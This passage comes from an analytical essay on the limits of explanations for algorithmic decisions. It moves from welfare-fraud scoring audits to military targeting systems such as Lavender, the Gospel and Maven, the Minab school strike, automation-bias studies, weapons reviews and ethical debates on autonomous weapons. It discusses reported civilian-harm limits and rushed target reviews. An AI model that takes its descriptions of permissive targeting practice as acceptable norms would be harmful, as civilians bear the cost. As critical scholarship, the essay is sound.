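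An explanation is especially useful at this step, and an interpretable model makes it much easier to get one. If the curve shows that risk rises with the number of recent addresses, reviewers can ask how this affects someone who has been homeless or has fled a violent partner. They still have to decide whether the city may use the number of addresses to assess risk.

**Error rates by group.** The city needs to know how often the score is wrong and for whom. Say that investigators find serious errors in 320 of the 800 flagged applications. That leaves 480 people whom the score wrongly flagged, but the city doesn't yet know how many errors it missed. So the investigators also check a random sample of 460 of the 9,200 unflagged applications and find 14 with serious errors. This suggests that there are about

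$$9{,}200 \times \frac{14}{460} = 280$$

in all, so the score catches a little over half of an estimated 600. The Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit recommends adding random samples in El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023), in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, its advice on selecting welfare recipients for re-examination.

Next, the reviewers divide the results by sex, nationality, parenthood and so on. They choose a measure of fairness and defend their choice, as Amsterdam did. They also need margins of error, because 14 cases are too few to tell us much about any single group. An explanation can't reveal a gap between groups, but it can help locate the criterion responsible once somebody has found the gap. The developers can then remove that criterion and run the tests again.

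**Consequences.** The same 480 mistakes could do little harm or a great deal, depending on what follows a flag. If each leads to a ten-minute phone call, they take up 80 hours of people's time. If each holds up payment for four weeks, people with little money wait a total of 1,920 weeks for it. Reviewers need records of delays, debts and home visits, and interviews with people who have been investigated, because the model's explanation contains none of this. The explanation could also affect the investigation, since an officer who reads that an applicant's assets look suspicious may search until he finds something. The city can test for that by withholding the reasons from some officers.

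**Alternatives.** The city should test the score against the existing caseworkers, random checks, a simple rule and a better application form, all to the same standard. Checking 800 applications at random would find about 48 of the 600 errors, while the score finds 320. If a simple rule that flags missing payslips and mismatched addresses found 300 with the same number of checks, the city would have to justify building, auditing and explaining the score to find 20 more. An explanation can also point to a cheaper remedy. If the model relies heavily on one answer about shared housing, perhaps applicants are misunderstanding the question and the city should rewrite it.

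**Individual explanation and appeal.** If the score passes the earlier checks, each person it affects needs to know which of her data counted, why the city considers them relevant, what would have changed the result and how to correct a mistake. Explanation is indispensable at this stage because she is often the only person who can spot an error, such as a bank account wrongly recorded as hers. The reviewer who hears her appeal must be able to consider new evidence and overrule the score.

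The city should also record who appeals and the outcome. Officials should not treat the number of successful appeals as the number of mistakes. If 30 of the 480 wrongly flagged people appeal and 24 win, the other 456 mistakes remain uncorrected. When an appeal reveals a fault in the data or the rule, officials should find everyone else whose case has the same fault and correct those cases without waiting for complaints.

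## What can an explanation show about a recommended military target?

A welfare applicant who learns why the city flagged her can point out a mistake, such as a bank account that isn't hers. A man whom an army has flagged as a possible target gets no such explanation, and he can't appeal after the strike. Whoever approves the attack has to find the mistakes he could have pointed out, often in much less time than the applicant has.

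In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) distinguish military decision-support programs that process intelligence, for example by spotting vehicles in drone footage or translating intercepted calls, from those that nominate targets. They worry more about nomination, because it lets people offload the decision about who might live or die. But they concede that both can produce the same mistakes. For example, a mistranslated call can put someone on a target list, as can a bad score from a nomination program.

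Targeting support usually works in four steps. Software gathers data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted calls and older records. It then picks out objects that look military, or people whose records resemble those of known fighters. Analysts see the results as marks on a map, a ranked list, or a score for each person. Where people are scored, somebody must choose the score above which a person counts as a possible target. Finally, an analyst checks the proposed target and a commander decides whether to attack, when, and with what weapon.

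The US military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the system classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans in close to real time. The system includes Anthropic's language model Claude, which ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. Claude presumably writes these drafts from the same records that the system used to recommend the target. If so, an error in those records would give the commander a mistaken recommendation with a well-written justification.

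### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law, the law on how armies may fight, has three main rules for attacks, set out in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Israel and the United States haven't joined the treaty, but both accept the basic rules.

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants, at civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. If attackers doubt whether someone is a civilian, they must presume that the person is.

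The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons, methods and timing that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive.

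Suppose a program flags a man because he often phones three known fighters and has visited an arms depot twice. This explanation is relevant to distinction but doesn't settle it. He could be a fighter or a mechanic who came to repair the generator, so an analyst has to find out what he was doing at the depot.

The explanation doesn't help with the other two rules. Suppose the man is a fighter who drives supplies. At night he sleeps in a house with eight relatives, and in the morning he drives alone along an empty road. The explanation for why he was flagged is the same at both times. A commander who wants to bomb the house has to judge whether stopping one driver is worth eight civilian lives, and whether waiting until morning is feasible. The explanation doesn't include the relatives or the road, because neither affected the score.

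### More wrong flags than right ones

Distinction is difficult enough when combatants are a small part of the population. Take an invented territory of 1,000,000 people, of whom 10,000 are combatants. A program flags 90 percent of the combatants and only 1 percent of the civilians:

$$10{,}000 \times 0.90 = 9{,}000 \qquad 990{,}000 \times 0.01 = 9{,}900$$

The chance that a flagged person is a combatant is therefore

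$$\frac{9{,}000}{9{,}000 + 9{,}900} = 47.6\%$$

so more than half of the flags are wrong. The developers could still truthfully report that the program classifies 98.9 percent of the population correctly, because it leaves 980,100 civilians alone.

An analyst cannot pick out the 9,900 civilians by reading their explanations, because the program flagged them for having data that look like a combatant's. Sami repairs phones and Karim fires rockets, but both have changed their phone numbers four times, talk to several fighters and have moved house twice since the war began. Both men get the same explanation, which is faithful in both cases and will seem convincing to anyone who already expects to see a combatant.

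Evidence of a different kind would be more useful. Suppose analysts check every flag against a source that doesn't depend on phone records, and it confirms 80 percent of the flagged combatants but only 5 percent of the flagged civilians. If they drop the unconfirmed flags, the list still contains 495 civilians along with 7,200 combatants, so about 94 percent of the remaining flags are right. An explanation can help analysts choose such a check, although only the check removes civilians from the list. If analysts know that phone contacts drove the score, they can see that a second program using the same phone records would add little.

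### Lavender and the Gospel

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call published an investigation into how Israel chose targets in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers had told the journalist Yuval Abraham about a program called Lavender. According to The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), which drew on the same accounts, Lavender at one stage listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men with suspected links to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

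Human Rights Watch (2024) describes Lavender as a program that scores residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. A high score may reflect a person's social connections, membership of a chat group with a suspect, or frequent changes of phone or address, all of which are common among civilians in a war. Human Rights Watch believes that the program learned from labelled examples of suspected militants and a much larger unlabelled population, in which nobody has confirmed who is a civilian. The military would therefore have to investigate a separate sample to find out how often the program flags civilians.

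The officers said that the military checked a random sample, found Lavender to be 90 percent accurate, and approved its widespread use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. Longreads (2024), which reprints part of the investigation, adds that he mainly used this time to confirm that the target was male, and that officers didn't have to check why the machine had chosen a target. Two sources told the Guardian that in the early weeks they were allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant. For top commanders, the limit was reportedly above 100. The limit on civilian deaths changed during the war and at one point fell to five.

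A related program, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports the military's claim that the Gospel speeds up targeting while reducing civilian casualties, and critics' reply that it is unproven. A third program, "Where's Daddy?", alerts operators when a marked person's phone enters a particular place, reportedly often the family home.

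In its response to the Guardian, the Israeli military denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. It also said that analysts must verify each target independently, that commanders weigh the expected harm separately for each strike, and that it has no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

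Human Rights Watch couldn't document when and where the military used these tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, rely on later Washington Post reporting and think the claim about reviews lasting seconds was probably incorrect. They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept. But Human Rights Watch found a February 2023 presentation in which a senior officer of Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that developed Lavender, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool based on the same technology. The presentation is hard to reconcile with the denial that such a tool exists. The denial about procedure is harder to test, because officers under pressure can skip independent checks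 that an army requires.

The 90 percent figure is also less informative than it sounds. If it means that 90 percent of the names were right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were wrong. If it means that Lavender found 90 percent of known militants, as in the example of the invented territory, the share of wrong names could be far higher. The figure also depends on how the military defines an operative. One officer told the Guardian that when the military used a broader definition, the program began to list police officers and civil defence workers. Under that definition, a police officer on the list would count as a correct result.

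Commanders also decide how high a score must be for the program to flag someone. Suppose that, in the invented territory, they want more targets and lower the threshold until the program flags 95 percent of combatants and 3 percent of civilians. This adds 500 combatants and 19,800 civilians to the list. A faithful explanation of any one flag could include the new threshold, but it would not show how many civilians the change added.

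### What only a commander could correct

Some of the alleged problems in Gaza concern who was listed as a target, and explaining why the system flagged each person might have helped with those. Others arise from decisions about how to attack.

| Problem | Would explaining the flag help? | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody else now has the suspect's phone | Yes, by showing that the score depends on the phone | An analyst who finds out who has it |
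| Police officers are on the list | Yes, by revealing what counts as an operative | Whoever sets the definition |
| Officers review a target in 20 seconds | Only if they get time to read the explanation | Commanders who set the pace |
| A strike on one junior militant may kill 15 civilians | No | Commanders who set the limit |
| Pilots bomb him at home rather than elsewhere | No | Commanders who choose the time, place and weapon |

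To compare the two kinds of problem, imagine 1,000 strikes on suspected junior militants. One hundred of the suspects are really civilians, and every strike also kills 15 other civilians, for a total of 15,100 civilian deaths. If explanations let analysts catch every mistake and cancel those 100 strikes, the other 900 would still kill 13,500 civilians. If commanders instead carried out all 1,000 strikes, mistakes included, but allowed each to kill only five other civilians, the total would fall to 5,100.

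These figures show how little better identification can achieve if the permitted harm is high. They aren't estimates of deaths in Gaza, because real strikes can kill more or fewer people than the limit. Sarah Harrison, a former lawyer at the US Department of Defense, told the Guardian that 15 civilian deaths might occasionally be proportionate, but that no army can set an acceptable number for a whole category of targets and assume that each strike will be lawful. The IDF says much the same about its own procedures, so the dispute is mainly over whether commanders followed them.

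An explanation could also accurately describe an unlawful purpose. Human Rights Watch cites media reports that one of the Gospel's categories was "power targets", civilian structures that the military attacked to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas. If a program lists an apartment tower for that reason, explaining the listing does not make the tower a military objective.

### The school in Minab

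On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials put the death toll at 168 or more, and most of the dead were children. The site had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but the school had its own website, and a wall had separated it from the compound since 2016 or earlier.

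The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises the Los Angeles Times' account of what went wrong. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Others reviewed the site several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, relaying Bloomberg's account of an unpublished Pentagon inquiry, also mentions compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. It reports no evidence that an AI system chose the school by itself.

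In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials blame the people who compiled the target lists. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer comparison of satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. That may be true of software directed to look for changes, but Maven was working from a record that still listed the building as a military facility.

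An explanation could have faithfully reported that the program nominated the building because the target database listed it as a naval facility, even though the building was a school. A more useful explanation would have given the source of that classification and the date of the latest image behind it. According to the New York Times, as cited by the Decoder, the images were seven years old. An officer who saw that date would have had a good reason to ask for a new image. For a fixed target, dates and sources may therefore help a reviewer more than a list of weighted features.

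The reviewer also needs time and a duty to act. American doctrine includes vetting, a separate check of the intelligence behind a target, but commanders don't have to use it. It is unclear whether they used it before this strike. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Spending half an hour on each would take about 500 hours, or one working day for about 63 analysts. But the compound had probably been on a target list for years, so analysts could have reviewed it before the war began.

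### Taking advice about an aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; final version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested whether 9,000 adults in nine countries would accept wrong advice in an imagined military setting. After five practice rounds, each participant looked at ten aircraft for seven or ten seconds and used features such as wing shape to decide whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

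Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly were less likely to follow the algorithm than those who had got them all wrong.

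But somebody who changes an answer may be correcting a mistake, so these rates don't measure misplaced trust. Kahn and colleagues ran the same test on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education, and looked at wrong advice separately. In the easier rounds with advice from an algorithm, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent.

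Those percentages include rounds with correct advice, in which nobody could have followed bad advice. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate that 8.3 percent of cadets and 18.2 percent of the public would follow it, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences. They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds. That figure seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change, so it is weak evidence of distrust in the algorithm.

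The cadets' results are encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain them. However, the cadets were volunteers in a survey, the public had taken the test three years earlier, and nobody saw an explanation of the advice. In the easier rounds, participants could also check the advice by looking at the wings. An officer deciding whether a man belongs to an armed group has no such picture to consult, and the experiment didn't include decisions about acceptable harm. Explanations might not have helped much, since the heatmaps did little to help clinicians reject a biased model's predictions.

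These findings don't transfer easily to autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human intervention. Wood and colleagues point out that once such a weapon is active, no operator is there to accept a bad recommendation, so the main concern is often whether the weapon is reliable. They give the example of a South Korean anti-tank missile whose makers advertise an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 images. Those images would last between 3.7 and 9.3 hours as a film, and Wood and colleagues ask whether that is enough for a weapon that will probably kill people. The running time is a rough guide at best, since 800,000 varied photographs would teach the algorithm more than ten hours of footage of the same tank. But their question is about testing, and explaining a single shot can't answer it.

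### The case for targeting support

People make terrible mistakes without such tools, and sometimes by ignoring them. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Trusting automation can also be deadly. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which errors by the Patriot missile system and crews' habit of relying on its automatic settings contributed to three deaths.

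Targeting support can also save a lot of work. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an American targeting unit that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Commanders could use the time saved to take better precautions, such as finding out who else is in a building or waiting for the supply driver to leave home. They could also use it to attack more targets. One of the officers in Gaza said that if a strike didn't go ahead, they moved on at once because another 36,000 people were on the list.

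Some tools are meant specifically for precautions. The Israeli military divided Gaza into 620 blocks and used mobile phone data to map how many residents had left each one. Human Rights Watch warns that this information was unreliable because Israel had cut off the electricity and people couldn't charge their phones. Suppose 600 of a block's 1,000 residents with phones leave, and 300 of the 400 who stay have flat batteries. The map would show the block as 90 percent empty when 40 percent of the people were still there. "Only 100 phones remain active" would be a faithful explanation of the figure, but a planner would have to know about the power cuts to see why the figure was misleading.

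Evidence that these tools have protected civilians is scarce. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no sign that it had reduced harm. Civilian deaths rose after Maven arrived, but that doesn't show that Maven caused the increase. Changes in American policy also contributed, according to Bureau of AI's summary of the investigation, *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*.

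The Syrian case shows that a decision can be wrong even when the program is right. During an American raid in 2019, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, which was carrying a farm worker and two friends. A ground commander called in an attack that killed the friends and left the worker without his right arm. An explanation of how Maven recognised the vehicle would not have helped anyone decide whether the people inside were combatants.

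The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and monitors respect for the Geneva Conventions, accepts that such tools can help people make decisions but recommends that armies use them to support human judgment, not replace it. Human Rights Watch cites two ICRC warnings, that people under pressure to produce many targets may rely on the tools too much and that a faster pace of war may leave too little time to examine the information behind an attack. Both warnings imply that an army that adopts a faster tool should decide in advance how much of the saved time its analysts will spend on checking.

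### What a reviewer needs besides the explanation

An officer who approves a strike needs to see where the information came from, how old it is, and whether an independent source supports it. For the supply driver, she also needs an up-to-date estimate of who is in the house, what the army would gain by stopping him, and what other times, places and weapons are available. She should be able to refuse or postpone the strike without proving that the program is wrong, because the law requires her to presume that anyone whose status is in doubt is a civilian.

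Someone other than the officers should review the program as a whole. They need to know how many civilians it flags under current conditions, which definition of a combatant its developers used, and who last changed the threshold. They can also add invented targets with obvious faults to the queue, as an auditor might do with loan files, to see whether officers exercise judgment. This test would reveal far more than a rule requiring officers to make independent checks.

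After strikes, reviewers should compare the expected harm with the actual harm. Suppose commanders predicted two civilian deaths in each of 50 strikes, or 100 in all, and investigators count 350. Even if every prediction came with a clear explanation, the army has been underestimating the harm and should correct its method before it relies on another estimate.

Most of this evidence is secret. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) distinguishes internal transparency, which lets an army's own operators understand a system, from external transparency, which lets outsiders examine it. Armies are much more willing to provide internal transparency, partly because an enemy who knows how a system works could feed it false data. One way to protect both secrets and civilians would be to give inspectors from outside the chain of command access to the full records and the power to publish their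 conclusions.

After the Minab strike, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. Military Times reported in late March that they were still waiting for an official explanation.

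## Would explainability make an autonomous weapon acceptable?

An officer can refuse to attack a target that software proposes, but nobody has that chance with an autonomous weapon once it is active. The person who launches it may not know which targets it will hit, or exactly when. Most of the checking therefore has to happen in advance. The main legal check is the weapons review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires of states that have joined the treaty. The United States reviews new weapons under its own rules.

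### What a weapons review examines

A state that develops or buys a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. *Algorithmic fog of war*, an article on opaque models and the law of armed conflict, gives the example of a machine that fires poison darts. The machine is unlawful because of the poison, whatever software aims it. If the same software aims ordinary bullets, the reviewers have to find out whether it can distinguish soldiers from civilians.

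A weapon can be indiscriminate even when everybody understands how it works. In 1995 Serb forces in Croatia fired M-87 Orkan rockets at Zagreb. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later found the rocket indiscriminate in that attack, because nobody could aim it at a particular target in the city. From the edge of its range, it could land about a kilometre off. An engineer could have explained why each rocket landed where it did, but the explanation wouldn't have made the rockets more accurate.

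Suppose a manufacturer demonstrates a new drone to the reviewers. It attacks an old tank, and a faithful log shows that the model responded to the turret, the tracks and the heat of the engine. Those are sensible signs of a tank, but the log describes one attack on a clear morning, and the reviewers have to judge thousands of attacks that haven't happened yet. If eight conditions affect the model's output, such as the light, the angle and the distance, and each has five possible settings, there are

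$$5^8 = 390{,}625$$

combinations. A reviewer who read one explanation a minute for eight hours a day would need 814 working days to get through them. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, makes a similar point. He argues that a set of explanations prepared before a mission would be either too long to use or too short to cover what the weapon might encounter.

Reviewers therefore have to rely mainly on tests. If a weapon attacks the wrong thing with probability *p*, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a mistake is

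$$(1 - p)^n$$

Setting this to 5 percent gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a mistake, the reviewers can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. To show that it is below 0.1 percent, they need about 3,000 trials without a mistake.

The trials also have to resemble the weapon's real use, since a weapon that performs perfectly in the desert may still fail in a city. The reviewers can account for this by approving a weapon only for certain conditions, such as open sea away from shipping lanes. An explanation can help them choose what to test. If the log shows that the drone responds to hot engines, they can park a bus with a hot engine among the tanks to see whether the drone targets it.

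No number of trials can show the reviewers which error rate is acceptable. The law doesn't require perfection, and *Algorithmic fog of war* urges states to discuss how reliable an opaque weapon should be.

### Explainable, predictable and reliable

A weapon is explainable if people can find out why it attacked something, and predictable if they can say beforehand what it will do in given circumstances. It is reliable if it is likely to perform satisfactorily in the conditions its makers intended it for. A weapon can have any one of these properties without the others, as four simplified examples show.

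| Weapon | Explainable? | Predictable? | Reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile that attacks any vehicle with caterpillar tracks | Yes | Yes | Only where there are no bulldozers |
| Drone with a neural network that recognises one type of warship | No | Yes, in waters like those of the tests | Yes, in the same waters |
| Drone that records its reasons faithfully, but whose choices shift with tiny changes in the light | Yes, afterwards | No | No |
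| Anti-personnel mine | Yes | Yes, except for who will step on it | Yes, it nearly always explodes |

A reviewer could approve the missile for use in an empty desert and the warship drone for use in the waters where engineers tested it. She should reject the drone that records its reasons, even though its log is more informative than any record the warship drone produces.

The mine is harder to classify. Arthur Holland Michel, in a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Even if it works perfectly, its operators can't know exactly what it will do, because they don't know what is in the tunnels. Wood replies that the same is true of soldiers sent into the tunnels. He thinks we should ask whether people can predict what a weapon will do given a particular input.

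That is a sensible test of the software, but a mine would also pass it, because everyone knows what a mine will do if someone steps on it. That person may be a soldier tomorrow or a child in ten years, which is why most states have joined the 1997 Ottawa treaty banning such mines. A commander using an autonomous weapon also needs to know what it is likely to encounter, and she can often control this better by limiting where and for how long it operates than by learning more about its software.

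### Wood's doubts about explanations

Wood accepts that explainable AI has military uses, but he thinks people expect too much of it. Many autonomous weapons contain little or no AI. Anti-radiation missiles fly towards radar signals, some anti-tank munitions respond to sound or ground vibrations, and the guns that defend ships against missiles select targets mainly by speed and heading. Wood considers explainability moot for such weapons, which militaries have used for decades.

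Anti-radiation weapons are arguably already explainable, since we know that they attack because they have detected a radar. But as Salmanowitz (2018) notes in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, some of these weapons can't recognise civilians nearby. The explanation of an attack would be the same whether the radar stood in an empty field or beside a clinic.

Some military AI is opaque, but Wood thinks its opacity may be harmless. His example is software that has outperformed human pilots in simulated dogfights. It may be impossible to explain why the software turned left rather than right, but civilians are unlikely to be between two fighter jets at close range. This argument depends on the jets being close. The crew of the USS Vincennes, who never saw their target up close, shot down an airliner they had mistaken for a fighter.

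Wood mainly argues that the people who use a weapon need to predict what it will do, and that this doesn't require explaining it. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read an explanation during the attack. A supervisor who can stop the attack may have only seconds to do so. A short explanation may leave out whatever is about to go wrong, while a fuller one may take too long to read or require knowledge of programming.

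Even a clear visual explanation can mislead the person relying on it. Wood borrows an example from Cynthia Rudin, in which a model produced two heatmaps for a photograph of a dog, one to explain why it might show a husky and the other why it might show a flute. The two heatmaps looked almost the same.

Wood also worries that explanations will create false confidence. Commanders may assume that somebody trained on one explainable system can safely take over another, or treat explainability as a formality to complete before deployment. Wood offers no experiment to support this, but the study of apartment prices is consistent with his concern, because people who could read the model were worse at correcting its large mistakes.

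Wood would rather have each opaque system work with a human "handler", as a combat dog does. A dog's mind is also opaque, but a good handler knows when the dog will behave and when it won't. Wood's dog, Buddy, has at least six ways of sniffing. One means he thinks there may be food nearby, and another means he knows there is and hopes to reach it before Wood does. Wood can tell them apart in time to put Buddy on the lead. A stranger who had read that the second kind is "faster and more frantic" would still need to know what Buddy's ordinary sniffing looks like. An animal psychologist might explain dogs much better than Wood can and still be worse at predicting what Buddy will do.

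The analogy shows that people can predict behaviour they can't explain, but it suits some weapons better than others. A handler usually works with one dog and stays close to it, while an army may launch hundreds of drones that fly out of contact. An update can change every drone's behaviour overnight, and the handlers' instincts will still fit the old version. A handler's feel for a weapon is also of little use to an inspector or a court if he can't put it into words, and Wood admits he can't fully describe the cues he gets from Buddy.

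Wood also makes generous assumptions: that armies are trying to obey the law, that they set their weapons to hold fire in doubtful cases, and that the weapons don't keep learning in the field. An outsider who isn't sure of these things has more reason than a handler to want an explanation.

Wood thinks engineers benefit most from explainability. If a drone attacks a bus during a trial, they can fix the drone much faster once they know that the engine's heat caused the attack. Salmanowitz had made the related point in 2018 that explaining a weapon wouldn't improve its ability to tell civilians from combatants, but would help people understand the limits of that ability before they used the weapon.

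She also suggested that designers could allow a weapon to attack only if its own explanation met certain criteria. This would work only if the explanation were faithful. If a model mistook a bus for a tank, its explanation might list a turret and tracks and so meet the criteria.

### When opacity may break the law

*Algorithmic fog of war* takes a harder line than Wood. It argues that armies turn to opaque models for the tasks they find hardest to program, such as finding targets in a crowded city while the enemy jams communications. Nobody can write rules for every situation, so developers train a model on examples, much as people learn to ride a bicycle without being able to explain how. It then considers what the law requires at each stage of the weapon's life.

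During development, the state must establish that the weapon can distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. This is harder when the model is opaque, because testers can't tell whether it has learned what a tank looks like or some other feature that the tanks in the training images happened to share. The article compares explainability to requiring students to show their working in an exam. Tests can reveal some of these mistakes, but only if testers think to include the right cases.

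Before deploying an autonomous weapon, a commander has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and she can't do that without some idea of how the weapon will behave. The article largely agrees with Wood on this point. She needs to know what the weapon will do in the place where she plans to use it, but the article doesn't expect her to audit an algorithm when lives are at stake. The developers should already have found the weapon's weaknesses and reported them. The article cites an inquiry into the Patriot accidents of 2003, which blamed them partly on developers who hadn't looked hard enough for the system's weaknesses, so its operators didn't know about them.

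After an unlawful attack, the state must try to prevent another and, in serious cases, put those responsible on trial. Suppose an army has 400 identical drones and one of them attacks an ambulance. If investigators discover that the model misclassified the stretcher rack on the roof as a rocket launcher, engineers can correct all 400. If nobody can find the cause, the army must either ground the drones or keep using them and risk killing another ambulance crew. Sometimes little is left to investigate because the weapon destroyed itself in the attack.

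Opacity can also protect people from prosecution. For most war crimes, the International Criminal Court requires proof that the accused intended the result or knew that it would occur in the ordinary course of events. A commander who used an opaque weapon may be able to say truthfully that she did not know what it would do.

The article illustrates the difficulty using the case of Michael Coscia, an American trader whose software moved prices by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. The court could establish his intent because of testimony that he had asked for software that did this. If he had asked only for a profitable program, and it had learned the trick by itself, convicting him would have been much harder.

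*Algorithmic fog of war* concludes that using a fully opaque weapon could violate the law of armed conflict, although no rule mentions opacity. The argument about development depends on whether testing can give people enough foresight without an explanation of how the model works. Alex London's argument about medicine suggests that it sometimes can. But an enemy, unlike a tumour, can learn how the system works and adapt to it. An enemy who captures one drone may find out how to fool the rest of the fleet, so an error rate measured in testing may be badly out of date two months later.

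The argument about the aftermath seems stronger, because Wood's appeal to handlers doesn't address it. A handler may have known that the drone was unpredictable near hospitals without being able to say what went wrong in this attack. But opacity alone doesn't put the army in breach of its duty to prevent another attack, because the army can withdraw a weapon it doesn't know how to repair. Continuing to fly the drones after an unexplained attack on an ambulance would be much harder to defend.

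### Dignity

Some people would object to an autonomous weapon even if it were fully explainable and made fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned in 2013 that letting robots kill people might denigrate the value of life itself. On this view, a person who decides to kill someone should at least recognise that the victim is a human being whose life matters. A machine can't do this. If its explanation for shooting a man is that it detected the outline of a rifle and he was walking towards a fence, that explanation only describes the treatment Heyns objected to.

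Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that much ordinary warfare is no better. A gunner who shells a position 20 kilometres away doesn't consider each man there. Wood adds that some missile defence systems can shoot down crewed aircraft without human approval, and that critics of autonomous weapons seldom complain about them. He infers that handing life-and-death decisions to machines can't be the essential objection, though he concedes that critics may make an exception for these systems because they are defensive.

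Artillery is a good comparison, except that the gunner's commander has judged that there are enemy soldiers at the target and that there is reason to attack them now. When a weapon roams a city looking for armed men, nobody has made that judgment about the particular man it attacks. The objection is therefore strongest against weapons that pick out people, and much weaker against one that intercepts missiles.

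The principle that no machine should ever kill a person can lead to more deaths. Suppose soldiers guarding a base would mistakenly kill 20 civilians in a year and an autonomous gun would kill five. Anyone who holds the principle without exception has to accept 15 more deaths. Someone who instead treats dignity as one important consideration among several could accept the gun in this case and still refuse it if the soldiers would kill only six.

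### Responsibility

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, there may be nobody we can fairly blame. The programmers may have warned of its limits, the commander didn't choose the target and couldn't have foreseen the choice, and the machine can't be meaningfully punished. *Algorithmic fog of war* lists Sparrow among writers who have considered transferring accountability to the machine, but he rejected the idea. An explanation may identify what caused the attack without showing that anybody was at fault.

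The best reply is that people can be at fault for taking a risk even if they couldn't foresee the particular result. If a weapon attacks the wrong target once in every 1,000 attacks, and an army uses it for 10,000 attacks, the people who approved it should expect about ten mistakes. They can't know where the mistakes will happen, but they can be held responsible for accepting them. They can also be held responsible if nobody has estimated the error rate.

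This reply is mostly adequate, as long as the people in charge understand the weapon well enough to know what risk they are taking. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026) to UN negotiators, Stop Killer Robots calls users' functional understanding of a weapon a key part of meaningful human control, and says that responsibility is possible only with such control. Functional understanding is closer to Wood's idea of prediction than to an account of what happens inside the model.

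Sometimes everybody will have been careful and the weapon will still do something that no test had suggested. Armies already have well-made shells that go astray, and we usually call these cases accidents. They become harder to excuse when the same weapon has several.

### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make a different objection in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They argue that moral judgment can't be reduced to a list of rules that a machine could follow. They also think that even if a machine's choices were always as good as a person's, or better, its decisions would be morally deficient in at least one respect, because it couldn't make them for the right reasons.

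They ask us to imagine a racist who hates people of a certain ethnicity and would like to kill them. His country is justly defending itself against an invading army made up mostly of that group. He enlists, obeys the laws of war, and kills only enemy combatants. There is a good normative reason for each killing, since it helps to stop the invasion, but he is acting on his hatred. Most of us would be uneasy about sending him to fight.

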